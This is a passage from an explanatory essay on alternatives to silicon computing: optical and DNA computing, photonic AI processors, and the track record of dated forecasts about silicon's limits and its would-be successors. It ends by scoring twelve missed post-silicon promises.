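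That lack of interaction is a problem for a switch, in which one signal has to control another. Light affects light only inside special materials, and usually only weakly. Miller also lists conditions that any logic device must meet:

- Its output must be in the right form to drive the next device.
- It must be strong enough to drive at least two of them.
- Each stage must clean up the signal, so that errors don't build up.
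- Reflected light must not act as a new input.
- The device must work without very precise adjustment.
- The meaning of a signal must not depend on how much light was lost on the way.

Miller thought only one optical device, the type of switch used at Bell Labs, had met these conditions well enough for large systems. It coded each bit in the ratio between two beams, so equal losses in both made no difference. Bell Labs engineers later built a system with more than 60,000 light beams. Even so, *Optical logic?*, Stanford University's account of Miller's research, says this work increasingly suggested that the future of optics lay in connections.

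A faster optical switch wouldn't solve the problem, because silicon transistors can already switch in about a picosecond. Designers run chips far more slowly, mainly to keep them from melting. Light would help only if each operation used less energy than a silicon transistor, which already uses very little. *The physics of optical computing* (McMahon, 2023) puts the switching energy of a modern transistor below 10⁻¹⁷ joules, less than the energy of 100 photons of the infrared light used in fibres. Researchers are still looking for an optical transistor, but *An optical transistor of the nonlinear resonant structure* (2026) calls a practical one a significant challenge.

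Storage is no easier, because light keeps moving. A DRAM cell can hold a bit for 64 milliseconds between refreshes. In that time, light in a glass fibre travels about 13,000 kilometres. An optical memory therefore has to keep the light circulating and amplify it, or convert the bit into another form.

### Photonic AI processors

Researchers have mostly stopped trying to build general-purpose optical computers. Since the 2010s they have concentrated on one operation, multiplying a list of numbers by a grid of numbers, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. In a simple version, the brightness of each beam represents an input x, an optical element lets through a fraction w of it, and a detector adds up the light from several beams:

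y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The result is only approximate. McMahon notes that analog computers, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as brightness, are rarely precise to more than 10 bits. That is enough for running a neural network but not for keeping a bank's accounts.

An optical grid of 128 by 128 saves energy because it performs 16,384 multiplications each time light passes through it but needs only 128 inputs and 128 outputs. The multiplication itself uses almost no energy, so most of the energy goes into converting numbers into light and back. Each extra bit of precision roughly doubles the power a converter uses, so an 8-bit converter needs about 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. The saving also depends on using the same grid many times before changing it. This is harder for attention, a central operation in today's language models, because it multiplies numbers that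 keep changing.

Two companies published measured results in 2025. One was Lightelligence, whose processor, PACE, uses a 64-by-64 grid and finishes a pass in 3 nanoseconds. Liu, Hua and colleagues, who all work for Lightelligence, report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026) that PACE solved certain optimisation problems about 100 times as fast as commercial graphics chips. Short delays are a particular advantage on these problems.

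The other processor, from the American company Lightmatter, runs standard neural networks. On one image-recognition test, it was 97.8 per cent as accurate as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. The company says the processor's efficiency is comparable to that of existing electronic systems.

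That is generous, because Lightmatter's processor is much less efficient than Nvidia's H100 chip. McMahon's figures for the H100 are 4,000 trillion 8-bit multiplications a second at under 1,000 watts, or at least 4 trillion per watt, while Lightmatter's processor manages about 0.8 trillion. Lightmatter uses a 16-bit number format, so the comparison isn't exact, but the H100 would still be more than twice as efficient if the longer format halved its speed. The H100 also performs about 60 times as many multiplications a second. Lightmatter's photonic processor contains far more transistors than photonic components, 50 billion compared with one million.

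Running real networks accurately on light is still a considerable achievement that goes far beyond counting. Other recent machines are much smaller. The processor in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) has nine inputs and three outputs and fits into a standard equipment rack. Many published efficiency figures cover only the optical core and leave out the converters, memory or lasers. Partly for that reason, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) say in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* that it is still unclear when optical computing gives a whole system a lasting advantage, and they model complete systems to help answer that.

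### Light between the chips

Lightmatter opened its announcement of the processor by saying that today's problem is connecting millions of chips and that the company was "fully committed" to solving it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the company's recent products are overwhelmingly for connecting chips. One is the Passage M1000, a base for processor chips. Its built-in optical links can carry 114 trillion bits a second. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* says the company showed production hardware, including the M1000, in November 2025.

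Large AI models run on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and at current speeds copper cables work over only a few metres. Optical fibres already carried data over longer distances, with a plug-in module at each end to convert between light and electricity. Newer products move that conversion into the same package as the chip, which shortens the electrical path and saves power. Nvidia announced network switches of this kind in March 2025 and planned to release one family later that year and another in 2026. In October 2025 Broadcom said it was shipping such a switch, which handles 102.4 trillion bits a second.

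Google had gone further with its fourth-generation AI machines, which Jouppi and colleagues described in 2023. The machines join 4,096 chips through switches in which tiny mirrors steer light from one fibre to another. This is close to the use of optics Gordon Bell recommended in 1992. The mirrors do no computing, and electronics control where they point.

Optical links have therefore reached the last of the six stages, installed systems, while optical processors have not reached volume production. A forecaster in 1990 could have correctly predicted that light would become important in computing and still have been wrong to expect an optical computer.

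### Adleman's seven cities

DNA computing began in 1994, when Leonard Adleman of the University of Southern California solved a route-finding puzzle in a test tube. The puzzle had seven cities and 14 one-way roads, and the task was to find a route from a given start to a given finish that visits every city exactly once. Adleman described the method in *Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems*.

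A strand of DNA is a sequence made up of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. A binds to T and C binds to G, so every strand has a complement that binds to it. Adleman used this binding to compute.

1. Each city got a random sequence of 20 letters. The strand for a road combined the last 10 letters of the city it left with the first 10 of the city it reached.
2. Adleman mixed about 30 trillion copies of each road with as many copies of the complements of the cities. A city's complement stuck to a road that arrived there and to one that left, holding them end to end, and an enzyme joined the two. Within hours the tube was full of random routes.
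3. A copying reaction multiplied only the routes that began at the start and ended at the finish.
4. Adleman sorted the strands by length and kept those with 140 letters, which passed through seven cities.
5. Some of these visited one city twice and missed another. Adleman therefore used magnetic beads carrying the complement of one city, kept the strands that stuck to them, and repeated this for each of the other cities along the way.

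Any strand that survived encoded a correct route, and further copying reactions revealed the order of the cities. The work took about a week, though most people could solve the same puzzle with a pencil in about a minute.

The second step was appealing because trillions of molecules tried out routes at the same time. Adleman calculated that one joule was enough for about 2 × 10¹⁹ joining operations, compared with a billion operations in a supercomputer, and thought that molecules might conceivably compete with electronics on some problems in the near term. In 1999 the Clinton White House's *Applications*, a report chapter on nanotechnology, listed DNA computing among possible "paradigm shifts". Neither gave a date that anyone could check. Adleman's energy figure covered only the joining of strands, not the copying, sorting and laboratory equipment needed to find the answer.

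### More DNA than the Earth weighs

In his 1995 paper *On the Weight of Computations*, the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis pointed out a more basic problem with Adleman's method. It needs at least one molecule for every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of cities. Hartmanis showed that the DNA needed for about 200 cities would weigh more than the Earth.

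It is easy to check this with a rough calculation. Adleman's map had two roads for every city. On a map of 200 cities with the same ratio, a traveller has two choices at each of 199 steps, which gives

2¹⁹⁹ ≈ 8 × 10⁵⁹ routes.

Now suppose that each city has the shortest possible name. Three letters give only 64 different names, so 200 cities need four letters each, and a complete route has 800. A letter of DNA weighs about 5.5 × 10⁻²⁵ kilograms, so one copy of every route weighs

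8 × 10⁵⁹ × 800 × 5.5 × 10⁻²⁵ ≈ 3.5 × 10³⁸ kg.

This is about 60 trillion times the weight of the Earth, which is 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. On the same assumptions, 70 cities would need about 90 grams of DNA, but at around 155 cities the DNA would outweigh the Earth. Better chemistry could hardly help, because halving the weight of every molecule would allow only one more city.

This limit applies to brute-force search, which tries every route, not to the problem itself. Ordinary computers can rule out huge numbers of routes without checking them individually. In the same year as Adleman's experiment, Applegate, Bixby, Chvátal and Cook used such methods to solve a closely related problem, finding the shortest tour of 7,397 locations.

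DNA computing improved for a while. In 2002 Braich, Chelyapov, Adleman and colleagues solved a logic puzzle with 20 true-or-false variables. The answer had to satisfy 24 conditions, each of which could be met in three ways. The team made DNA strands for all 1,048,576 combinations and passed them through a series of gels, each of which held back the strands that met one condition. The single correct combination remained at the end. A laptop can check that many combinations in well under a second. The team thought the puzzle might be the largest problem anyone had solved without electronics, but saw little reason to expect DNA computers to compete with electronic ones without a technical breakthrough.

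### From computing to storage

Much of the effort has since moved to storing data in DNA. Storage avoids Hartmanis's problem because the amount of DNA grows in proportion to the data. Each letter can hold two bits, so using the weight given above, a gram could in theory hold about 450 billion gigabytes. DNA can also survive for thousands of years if kept cold and dry.

Storing data in DNA and reading it back is slow and expensive. In 2018 researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington reported storing 200 megabytes in more than 13 million strands and recovering all of it. A year later they built a machine that automated the whole process, and it took 21 hours to write and read back the word "hello". That is too slow for working memory, but long delays could be acceptable for an archive that people rarely open, if writing became cheap enough. Investors see some prospect of that.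 Atlas Data Storage, which the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience spun off in May 2025, started with $155 million.

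## Forecasts of silicon's own limits

Many of these alternatives won support because people expected silicon to reach its limits by a particular year. Forecasts of when silicon transistors would stop shrinking were mostly too early. Some forecasts of silicon's clock speed were far too high, and others were far too low.

### Predicted end dates

In 1997 R. Stanley Williams of HP called 2010 "a very dark curtain" in the Los Angeles Times article *Quantum Leaps*. He thought silicon had about four generations left, ending with features of 0.07 micrometres (70 nanometres). One limit was size, because a switch that uses only tens of electrons doesn't have reliably distinct on and off states. The other was cost, and *Quantum Leaps* warned that a chip factory might cost $10 billion or even $25 billion soon after 2000, so perhaps only one company could afford to build one.

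The size forecast was wrong. Intel was selling 65 nm chips by early 2006 and 32 nm chips in 2010. An industry table printed with the article forecast 90 million transistors per square centimetre for 2010, but Intel's six-core desktop chip of that year had about five times that density. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (Rieger, 2019) reports that the densest logic had passed 100 million transistors per square millimetre by 2019, more than 100 times the table's figure for 2010.

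The cost forecast was early but otherwise fairly good. Yu (1996) reported in *The Future of Microprocessors* that Intel's factories cost $200 million in 1986 and $2 billion ten years later. At that rate the cost would have reached $20 billion in 2006, but it took until about 2020. By then only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing to make the most advanced logic chips.

The next date was 2014, which a column in MIT Technology Review (2000) called a "widely accepted estimate" for when chipmakers would reach the limits of etching circuits in silicon. The column fiercely attacked the hype about molecular computers but repeated the silicon estimate without questioning it. In 2014, Intel started selling 14 nm chips.

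Popular Science's *Silicon is Slow* (2002) predicted that circuits would stop shrinking between 2012 and 2017, because finer circuits need light of shorter wavelengths, which air and lenses would eventually absorb before it reached the chip. Air and lenses do absorb the light that chipmakers now use for their finest circuits, so chipmakers put the whole machine in a vacuum and replaced the lenses with mirrors.

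In 2012, IBM researchers expected silicon to falter by 2020 as a way to make chips both smaller and faster, according to Weiss. In 2014, IBM's Wilfried Haensch said this would happen when features reached 5 nanometres, which Fierce Network put about six years away. In 2020, when silicon was predicted to falter, TSMC began volume production of its "5 nm" chips.

Haensch has a partial defence, because almost nothing on a "5 nm" chip is 5 nanometres across. IBM was also more careful elsewhere. In IEEE Spectrum's *IBM Pours $3 Billion Into Future of Nanoelectronics* (July 2014), the company gave no firm date for leaving silicon when asked. Progress also did slow, and TSMC's 2 nm process raised density by only 15 per cent in mixed designs.

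Whether Moore's law has ended depends on who is measuring. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) quotes Charles Leiserson of MIT as saying it has been over since at least 2016. But Rieger's figures show logic density still nearly doubling every two years, on average, up to 2019. Anyone who forecasts the end of silicon's progress therefore has to say which measure will stop improving, and what rate of improvement counts as stopping.

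### Forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 GHz

In 1989 Intel predicted that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at 250 MHz. The Pentium 4, released in November 2000, had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz, so the prediction was close on transistor count, but the actual clock speed was six times the predicted one.

In 1996, Yu forecast that a chip in 2006 would have 350 million transistors and run at 4 GHz. Both predictions were very good. Intel's main new desktop chip of 2006 had 291 million transistors, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz.

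The forecasts of 2001 were much bolder. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) concluded that Intel had clearly underestimated future gains in its 1989 forecast, and predicted a billion transistors and 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. In June, Intel (2001) announced that speeds would approach 20 GHz in about 2007. By December it was projecting 20 to 25 GHz for that year, according to Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001). AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* reprinted a company forecast of 10 GHz for 2005. The industry's official roadmap was more cautious, with 11.5 GHz in 2010, according to slides by Kahng (2002).

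| Forecast | Clock speed | Due | Fastest Intel desktop chip by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 0.25 GHz | 2000 | 1.5 GHz |
| Yu, 1996 | 4 GHz | 2006 | 3.8 GHz |
| Intel's fact sheet | 10 GHz | 2005 | 3.8 GHz |
| Intel, June 2001 | Nearly 20 GHz | 2007 | 3.8 GHz |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 11.5 GHz | 2010 | Just under 4 GHz |
| Gelsinger, 2001 | 20 to 30 GHz | 2010 | Just under 4 GHz |
| Popular Science, 2002 | Over 25 GHz | 2012 | About 4 GHz |

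Popular Science's numbers continued an existing trend. Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* points out that Intel's clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold, from 5 MHz in 1979 to 3.8 GHz in 2004. That is a doubling every 2.6 years. Ten more years at that pace, starting from the 2 GHz of 2002, gives 28 GHz.

The trend ended in October 2004, when Intel cancelled its 4 GHz Pentium 4 and moved the resources to chips with two processor cores. The company gave no specific reason, but an analyst blamed power and heat, according to Semiconductor Digest (2004). IBM sold a 5.2 GHz mainframe processor in 2010, and a 2024 Intel desktop chip reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts, but nobody sells a 10 GHz processor.

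Gelsinger's other forecast, for transistor count, was close, since Intel's six-core chip of 2010 had 1.17 billion transistors. All three transistor forecasts, for 2000, 2006 and 2010, were within about 20 per cent of the outcome. The same company's clock-speed forecasts, often made in the same sentences, ranged from a sixth of the actual speed to more than five times it.

### Why the clocks stalled

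A chip's switching power is αfCV², so engineers can raise the clock speed f without extra heat only if the voltage V keeps falling as transistors shrink. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained why the voltage stopped falling.

A transistor turns on when its gate reaches a threshold voltage. To switch quickly, it needs a supply voltage well above that threshold, so designers can't lower the supply voltage without losing speed unless they lower the threshold too. But a transistor still leaks current below its threshold, and at room temperature even an ideal one needs a 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage to cut that current by a factor of ten. Lowering the threshold from 300 to 150 millivolts would therefore multiply the leakage by about 300. The 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature, not size, so making transistors smaller doesn't reduce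 it.

From the mid-1990s, the supply voltage of processors was roughly 10 volts per micrometre of feature size, until the trend broke down at 130 nm and 1.3 volts. If it had continued, a 45 nm chip would have run at 0.45 volts. Real ones needed about 1 volt, and because switching power scales with the square of the voltage, they produced about five times as much heat from switching.

Chips were already hot by then. Designers had been doubling clock speeds with each generation, faster than the transistors improved, and the heat from each square centimetre had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s. Rieger puts the peak at about 100 watts per square centimetre, at the 65 nm node. The filament of a household light bulb gives off about 70 watts per square centimetre. Wires were a second problem because their resistance rose as they shrank, so they didn't get faster.

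Gelsinger had anticipated the heat problem. In the paper that predicted 20 to 30 GHz, he also calculated that, on existing trends, power would become "excessive and prohibitively large for any practical application". He recommended putting several processors on one chip, and Intel did so. Suppose two cores each run at half the speed of one fast core, and this lets the designer cut the voltage by 20 per cent. Together they use 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64 times the power of the fast core and do the same amount of work, provided the software can divide it between them. Chipmakers could therefore still use more transistors even though they couldn't run them faster.

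### What kept density rising

Five inventions did much of the work, and most of them were old by the time they reached a factory.

The first dealt with the insulator between the gate and the channel. By 2001 Intel's experimental transistors had an insulator just three atoms thick, and electrons were tunnelling through it. The gate's hold on the channel depends on its capacitance per unit of area, which is

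C = kε₀/t

where t is the insulator's thickness, ε₀ is a constant of nature and k is a property of the material. An insulator with five times the k can be five times as thick and work just as well. Intel said in December 2001 that its new "high-k" material reduced this leakage by a factor of 10,000. It had also promised that its 45 nm process would use a new insulator and enter production in about 2007, and it kept that promise.

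FinFETs came next. Their channel stands on edge like a fin and the gate covers three sides of it, which reduces leakage and takes up less area. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints finer patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength. Stacking flash cells added capacity without finer patterns.

| Technology | First demonstration | Volume production | Gap |
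|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked flash | 2007 | 2013 | 6 years |
| High-k gates | 1999 or earlier | 2007 | At least 8 years |
| FinFETs | 1989 | 2012 | 23 years |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 years |
| Gate-all-around transistors | 1988 | 2022 | 34 years |

The gaps depend heavily on what counts as a first demonstration. The name "FinFET" appears in the title of a paper from 2000, only 12 years before production. The first full-field EUV test chips date from 2008, according to ASML's *Making EUV*, which makes that gap 11 years. IBM introduced its version of the gate-all-around transistor, the nanosheet, in 2015, seven years before Samsung began producing a similar design. Measured from a demonstration that resembles the final product, all five gaps were about 6 to 12 years.

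That range is useful but optimistic, because it takes hindsight to know which demonstration resembled the final product, and the table includes only inventions that succeeded. It leaves out lithography with 157-nanometre light, for example, which chipmakers worked on for years and then abandoned. Each invention in the table also replaced a single part or step in a process that factories already ran, an advantage that a new kind of computer lacks.

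### Extreme ultraviolet's missed dates

The finest spacing that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

0.5 λ/NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The best machines before EUV had a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so their limit was about 71 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the first production machines had an NA of 0.33, so their limit is about 20. The finest wires on TSMC's "5 nm" chips are roughly 30 nanometres apart.

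In the late 1990s the industry expected EUV to be ready for the 65 nm node, in about 2005 or 2006, according to Nanowerk (2014). According to SemiWiki, the forecast made in 2003 was for 2009, the one made in 2005 was for 2011, and the one made in 2006 was for 2013. The date then moved to 2015. New Electronics reported that in 2012 Maria Marced, the president of TSMC Europe, expected to have fixed the problems within two years. The main difficulty was making the light bright enough to process wafers at a reasonable speed.

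EUV entered volume production in 2019 (Yen, *EUV lithography*), at the 7 nm node. EDACafe's *Major themes at SEMI ISS Europe* (2019) reported that Samsung and TSMC would use it to process more than 1,000 wafers a day that year. Measured from the first of these forecasts, the slip was about 13 years.

By the end of 2015, EUV had missed six dates. Laplace's rule of succession would have given it a one in eight chance of meeting the next one, the same as Nantero after its own six misses. Soon afterward, EUV became essential to every leading chipmaker and Nantero's technology disappeared. The missed dates were good evidence that the next date would be missed too, but nobody could tell from them whether the technology would ever arrive.

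Other evidence could have helped. The prototypes of 2006 processed one wafer every 20 hours, but the machines processed 9 an hour by early 2014 and 140 an hour by 2018. In about 2013 ASML, the only company close to selling production machines, had orders for ten of them worth around €1 billion. The alternative was also getting more expensive. Chipmakers had kept the 193-nanometre machines going by splitting one pattern across several exposures, which Rieger estimates added about 15 per cent to the cost of each square millimetre with every generation.

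### IBM's 0.7 nm chip

On 25 June 2026 IBM (2026) announced what it called the first chip technology below 1 nanometre. The technology bonds two wafers so that one layer of transistors sits above another. IBM says this puts nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice the density of the 2 nm chip it announced in 2021.

Like other recent node names, "0.7 nm" isn't the size of anything on the chip. IBM acknowledges this, but the label still misleads people. IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* first describes the nodes as 0.7 nanometres wide and only later explains that the number doesn't match the width of the chip's metal wires. Lee concluded that the transistor features were smaller than a strand of DNA, which is about 2.5 nanometres wide.

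The density claim is more informative. Under Moore's law, with density doubling every two years, it would have risen nearly sixfold in five years, but the densities in IBM's two announcements differ by less than a factor of two. Silicon is still improving, but on this evidence its density now takes about five years to double instead of two.

IBM expects production in "as early as the next 5 years", which means mid-2031. There is a precedent for that pace, since TSMC began volume production of its own 2 nm process four and a half years after IBM's 2 nm announcement. But IBM Research doesn't expect wide use of 2 nm chips until near the end of the decade, and 1.4 nm and 1 nm chips are due before this one, so 2031 looks like a best case. The Next Web's *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology* (2026) notes that IBM also depends on others to build the chip, because it gave up its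 own factories years ago. The evidence so far includes a working inverter, but the promised gains (50 per cent more performance or 70 per cent better energy efficiency) are projections. Lee reports that the team is still working on thermal problems.

In 2012, IBM researchers expected silicon to falter by 2020. The company's roadmap now projects that scaling will continue until at least 2036.

### What a rival has to beat

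Around the time of the first molecular logic gates, HP's Philip Kuekes expected to have something "somewhat competitive with silicon" in roughly ten years, but he added that "silicon is a moving target", according to AFCEA's *Alternative Chip Production Technology Opens Door to Far-Reaching Applications*. A new technology has to beat the silicon on sale when it ships, so comparing it with today's chips overstates how competitive it will be.

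The effect is easy to estimate. If a new device is A times as dense as silicon today, takes t years to reach the market, and silicon doubles its density every d years, the advantage at launch is

A / 2^(t/d)

A new device might be ten times as dense as today's silicon but ten years from production. If silicon's density doubles every two years, it will increase 32-fold in that time, and the new device will arrive with less than a third of silicon's density. If silicon's density doubles every five years, the new device will arrive 2.5 times as dense. If production is delayed another five years, it will be only 1.25 times as dense, which is probably too small an advantage to persuade anyone to switch.

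So the slowdown helps rivals, but density understates how quickly silicon improves. Rieger measures performance per watt per dollar. For general-purpose processors, it grew by a factor of 7 to 10 every two years in the late 1990s, and by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7 every two years from 2010 to 2017. Even at 2.4 times every two years, it would grow about 80-fold in a decade. But a growing share of the gains came from better chip design, some of which a rival could copy.

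Developers of a rival technology can also overestimate silicon. Anyone who relied on Intel's 2001 forecasts would have tried to beat a 20 GHz processor, when the processors that went on sale ran at 4 GHz. DRAM in 2020 was also less dense than the makers of the 2007 molecular memory had assumed. The safest comparison uses a range of improvement rates for silicon and treats speed, density and cost separately, because in the 2000s speed stalled while density kept doubling.

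## The forecasts scored together

The table lists the dated promises of post-silicon results from all these cases, each for a year that has already passed. Where someone gave a range of years, the table uses the last one. When a company missed a date and set another for the same product, only the first date counts, so Nantero's seven dates for NRAM take up one row. Heath and Williams share a row because they worked on the same project and both named 2009. A promise is a hit if the promised result existed by the end of that year. A plus sign means the slip is still growing.

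| Who and when | Promise | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Slip in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs, 1986 | Processors that run on light in the most powerful computers | 2006 | None | 20+ |
| Huang, 1990 | Computers built around optical chips | 2000 | None on sale | 26+ |
| Heath and Williams, 1999 | A molecular computer | 2009 | None | 17+ |
| Williams, 1999 | A 16-bit memory 100 nanometres across | 2001 | 64 bits in 2002, but far less dense | 1, or 25+ if density counts |
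| Molecular Electronics Corp., 2000 | Working models | 2002 | None known | 24+ |
| Williams, 2002 | Molecular memory products | 2012 | None | 14+ |
| Nantero, 2002 | NRAM on the market | 2004 | None; company closed in 2024 | 22+ |
| HP, 2010 | Memristor memory products | 2013 | None | 13+ |
| HP, 2014 | The Machine as a product | 2020 | A prototype using DRAM | 6+ |
| IBM, 2014 | Nanotube transistors ready for commercial use | 2022 | None | 4+ |
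| Intel and Micron, 2015 | 3D XPoint on sale | 2016 | On sale in 2017 | 1 |
| Microsoft, 2018 | A commercial quantum computer | 2023 | None | 3+ |

None of the twelve forecasts came true on time, and that count is more informative than the average delay. The average is over 14 years if density counts, but it mostly reflects how long ago people made the forecasts.

The rules leave out some well-known forecasts. imec tied its hope for indium gallium arsenide to a chip generation instead of a year. In 1995 Charles Platt suggested in Wired that a molecular memory might hold a billion books, but he gave no date. Other forecasts have dates that have not yet passed, including Hersam's for molecular circuits (2033), the one for mass-produced atom-thin chips (2031) and Snowcap's for a first superconducting chip by the end of this month.

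Forecasts about silicon did better under the same rules, if a number within 20 per cent of the outcome counts as a hit.

| Forecasts about silicon | Hits |
|---|---|
| Components or transistors per chip, for 1975, 2000, 2006 and 2010 | 4 of 4 |
| Density, for 2010 and 2020 | 0 of 2 |
| Clock speed, for various years from 2000 to 2012 | 1 of 7 |
| New processes in production (high-k gates, EUV, TSMC's 2 nm) | 2 of 3 |
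| The year silicon reaches its limit | 0 of 4 |

That makes seven hits in 20. The misses also went in both directions, whereas every miss in the post-silicon table was too optimistic.

### How much twelve misses prove

Suppose that all twelve dates were honest medians, so that each product was as likely to be early as late, and that the twelve were independent. The chance of no hits at all would be

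(1/2)¹² = 1/4,096

which is small enough to reject the idea. But the promises weren't independent. Four of them were about molecular electronics, and if molecules couldn't do the job, all four would fail together. Memristors, nanotubes and optical computers account for two each. If promises about the same technology always succeed or fail together, there are only six separate trials, and the chance of no hits rises to 1 in 64. Even those six had something in common, because all but the quantum computer had to compete with silicon while it was improving.

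Many of the dates probably weren't median estimates either. Williams's ten years for a molecular computer was a best case, and IBM's nanotube date was a goal. A company may also announce an ambitious date to attract investors, reserve time in a partner's factory and give its staff a target. If each date had only a 20 per cent chance of being met, and the outcomes were independent, twelve forecasts would all miss 7 per cent of the time, and six would all miss 26 per cent.

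With twelve independent trials, a success rate as high as 22 per cent would still produce no hits at least one time in 20; with six, the rate could be as high as 39 per cent. This record is therefore good evidence against reading such a date as a median, but it can't distinguish a true chance of one in 50 from one in three. Twelve misses have a Brier score of 0.64 if each date meant an 80 per cent chance of success, and 0.04 if it meant 20 per cent.

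### Why the dates slipped

Seven of the twelve dates depended on a device that its makers didn't fully understand or couldn't make uniformly. These were the four molecular promises and those of Nantero, IBM and Microsoft. HP and Nantero were wrong, at least in part, about what was switching inside their memories. IBM knew what its nanotubes did but couldn't place them close enough together or remove enough of the metallic ones.

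HP's two memristor dates slipped at least partly because its manufacturing partner gave the project low priority. The optical forecasts failed because switching with light used too much energy. 3D XPoint is the exception. The device worked and a factory was making it, though cost later ended production.

None of the twelve forecasts failed because of false data. Progress in silicon made most of these products less worth finishing, as it had with IBM's Josephson computer, but it didn't directly delay them.

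The cases also differ in how early anyone could have seen the problem. Hartmanis needed only a short calculation to show that Adleman's method couldn't handle large problems. Physicists already knew that plain graphene has no band gap when IBM announced its fast transistor. Intel could estimate the cost of Optane in advance, but it had to sell the product to find out how many customers would pay for it.

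### Laplace's rule over the next five years

Laplace's rule of succession can also estimate the chance that a technology arrives soon after many years without success. If it has not arrived in n years, the chance that it arrives in the next k is

k / (n + k + 1)

If a device has not arrived after 25 years, the chance that it will arrive in the next five is 5/31, or about 16 per cent. The rule assumes that the chance is the same every year and that, before any evidence, every yearly chance from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible. The second assumption makes the rule far too optimistic about young technologies, since it gives a newly announced device a five in six chance of arriving within five years.

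The answer also depends on when the count starts. Molecular computing gets 15 per cent counting from the 1999 logic gates, but 9 per cent counting from Aviram and Ratner's 1974 proposal.

The reference class matters even more. Six technologies that people hoped would replace silicon in processors have not done so since their early demonstrations: Josephson junctions (1966), optical processors (1990), DNA (1994), nanotube transistors (1998), molecular gates (1999) and IBM's graphene transistor (2010). Together they have gone 199 years without success. If all six had the same yearly chance of success, the rule would give each one only a 2.4 per cent chance (5/205) over the next five years.

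An atom-thin channel could instead be classed as a new part for an ordinary silicon chip. In that class, the five inventions that kept silicon's density rising all reached production, while 157-nanometre lithography and indium gallium arsenide channels did not. Five successes in seven give the next such part a (5 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 67 per cent, chance of ever reaching production. The chance of reaching it within five years is lower, and the class probably omits many forgotten failures.

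The estimate also depends on how strictly delivery is defined. The twelve promises in the table involve six technologies. If delivery means displacing the incumbent, none has succeeded, and the rule gives a seventh technology of the same kind a chance of 1/8. If it means that the promised product went on sale, 3D XPoint counts and the chance is 2/8. If it means that any product based on the technology went on sale, resistive memory built into other chips and optical links between chips also count, and the chance is 4/8. Two people who agree on all the facts could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of four.

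### What larger studies found

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication. If "very likely" means an 80 per cent chance, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated on computers and communication but badly overconfident about the rest overall.

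*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the actual wait was within 30 per cent of the predicted wait. For example, an event predicted in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. About 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. At those rates, about four of the twelve post-silicon promises should have succeeded. Only 3D XPoint comes close, and whether it passes depends on which months are used in the calculation.

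Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters overestimated the wait for a technology as often as they underestimated it. The post-silicon forecasts all underestimated it, perhaps because most came from people who were building or selling the technology. Of the nine attributes the study tested, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods worked best for predicting when.

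In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) report a much higher success rate. They collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sets of writings published between 1991 and 2000, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of the predictions, with partial credit allowed, and the average score was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

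Kott and Perconti defined delivery leniently. They counted a prediction as true if a complete system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Nantero's memory would arguably have qualified because of its space shuttle flight. They also removed predictions that were too vague and turned conditional ones into plain assertions. The lenient definition suits their purpose, since an army may not buy a weapon until it needs one, but it makes 0.76 a poor guide to whether a company will ship a product.

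They gave an even higher figure, 89 per cent, for predictions that pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active. Most of the post-silicon promises would pass that test too. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) summarises the work and gives the accuracy as "76% or better", a figure that should be quoted with the definition of accuracy behind it.

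Medical forecasts have also done well under a generous rule. In Shekelle and Goldman (2018), *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, experts reviewed 17 predictions made in 2001 about Alzheimer's and heart disease and judged 15 to be close to correct or at least "directionally correct". Three breakthroughs had occurred that nobody on the original panel had predicted. The military study didn't count such omissions, so its score doesn't show how many important technologies the forecasters missed.

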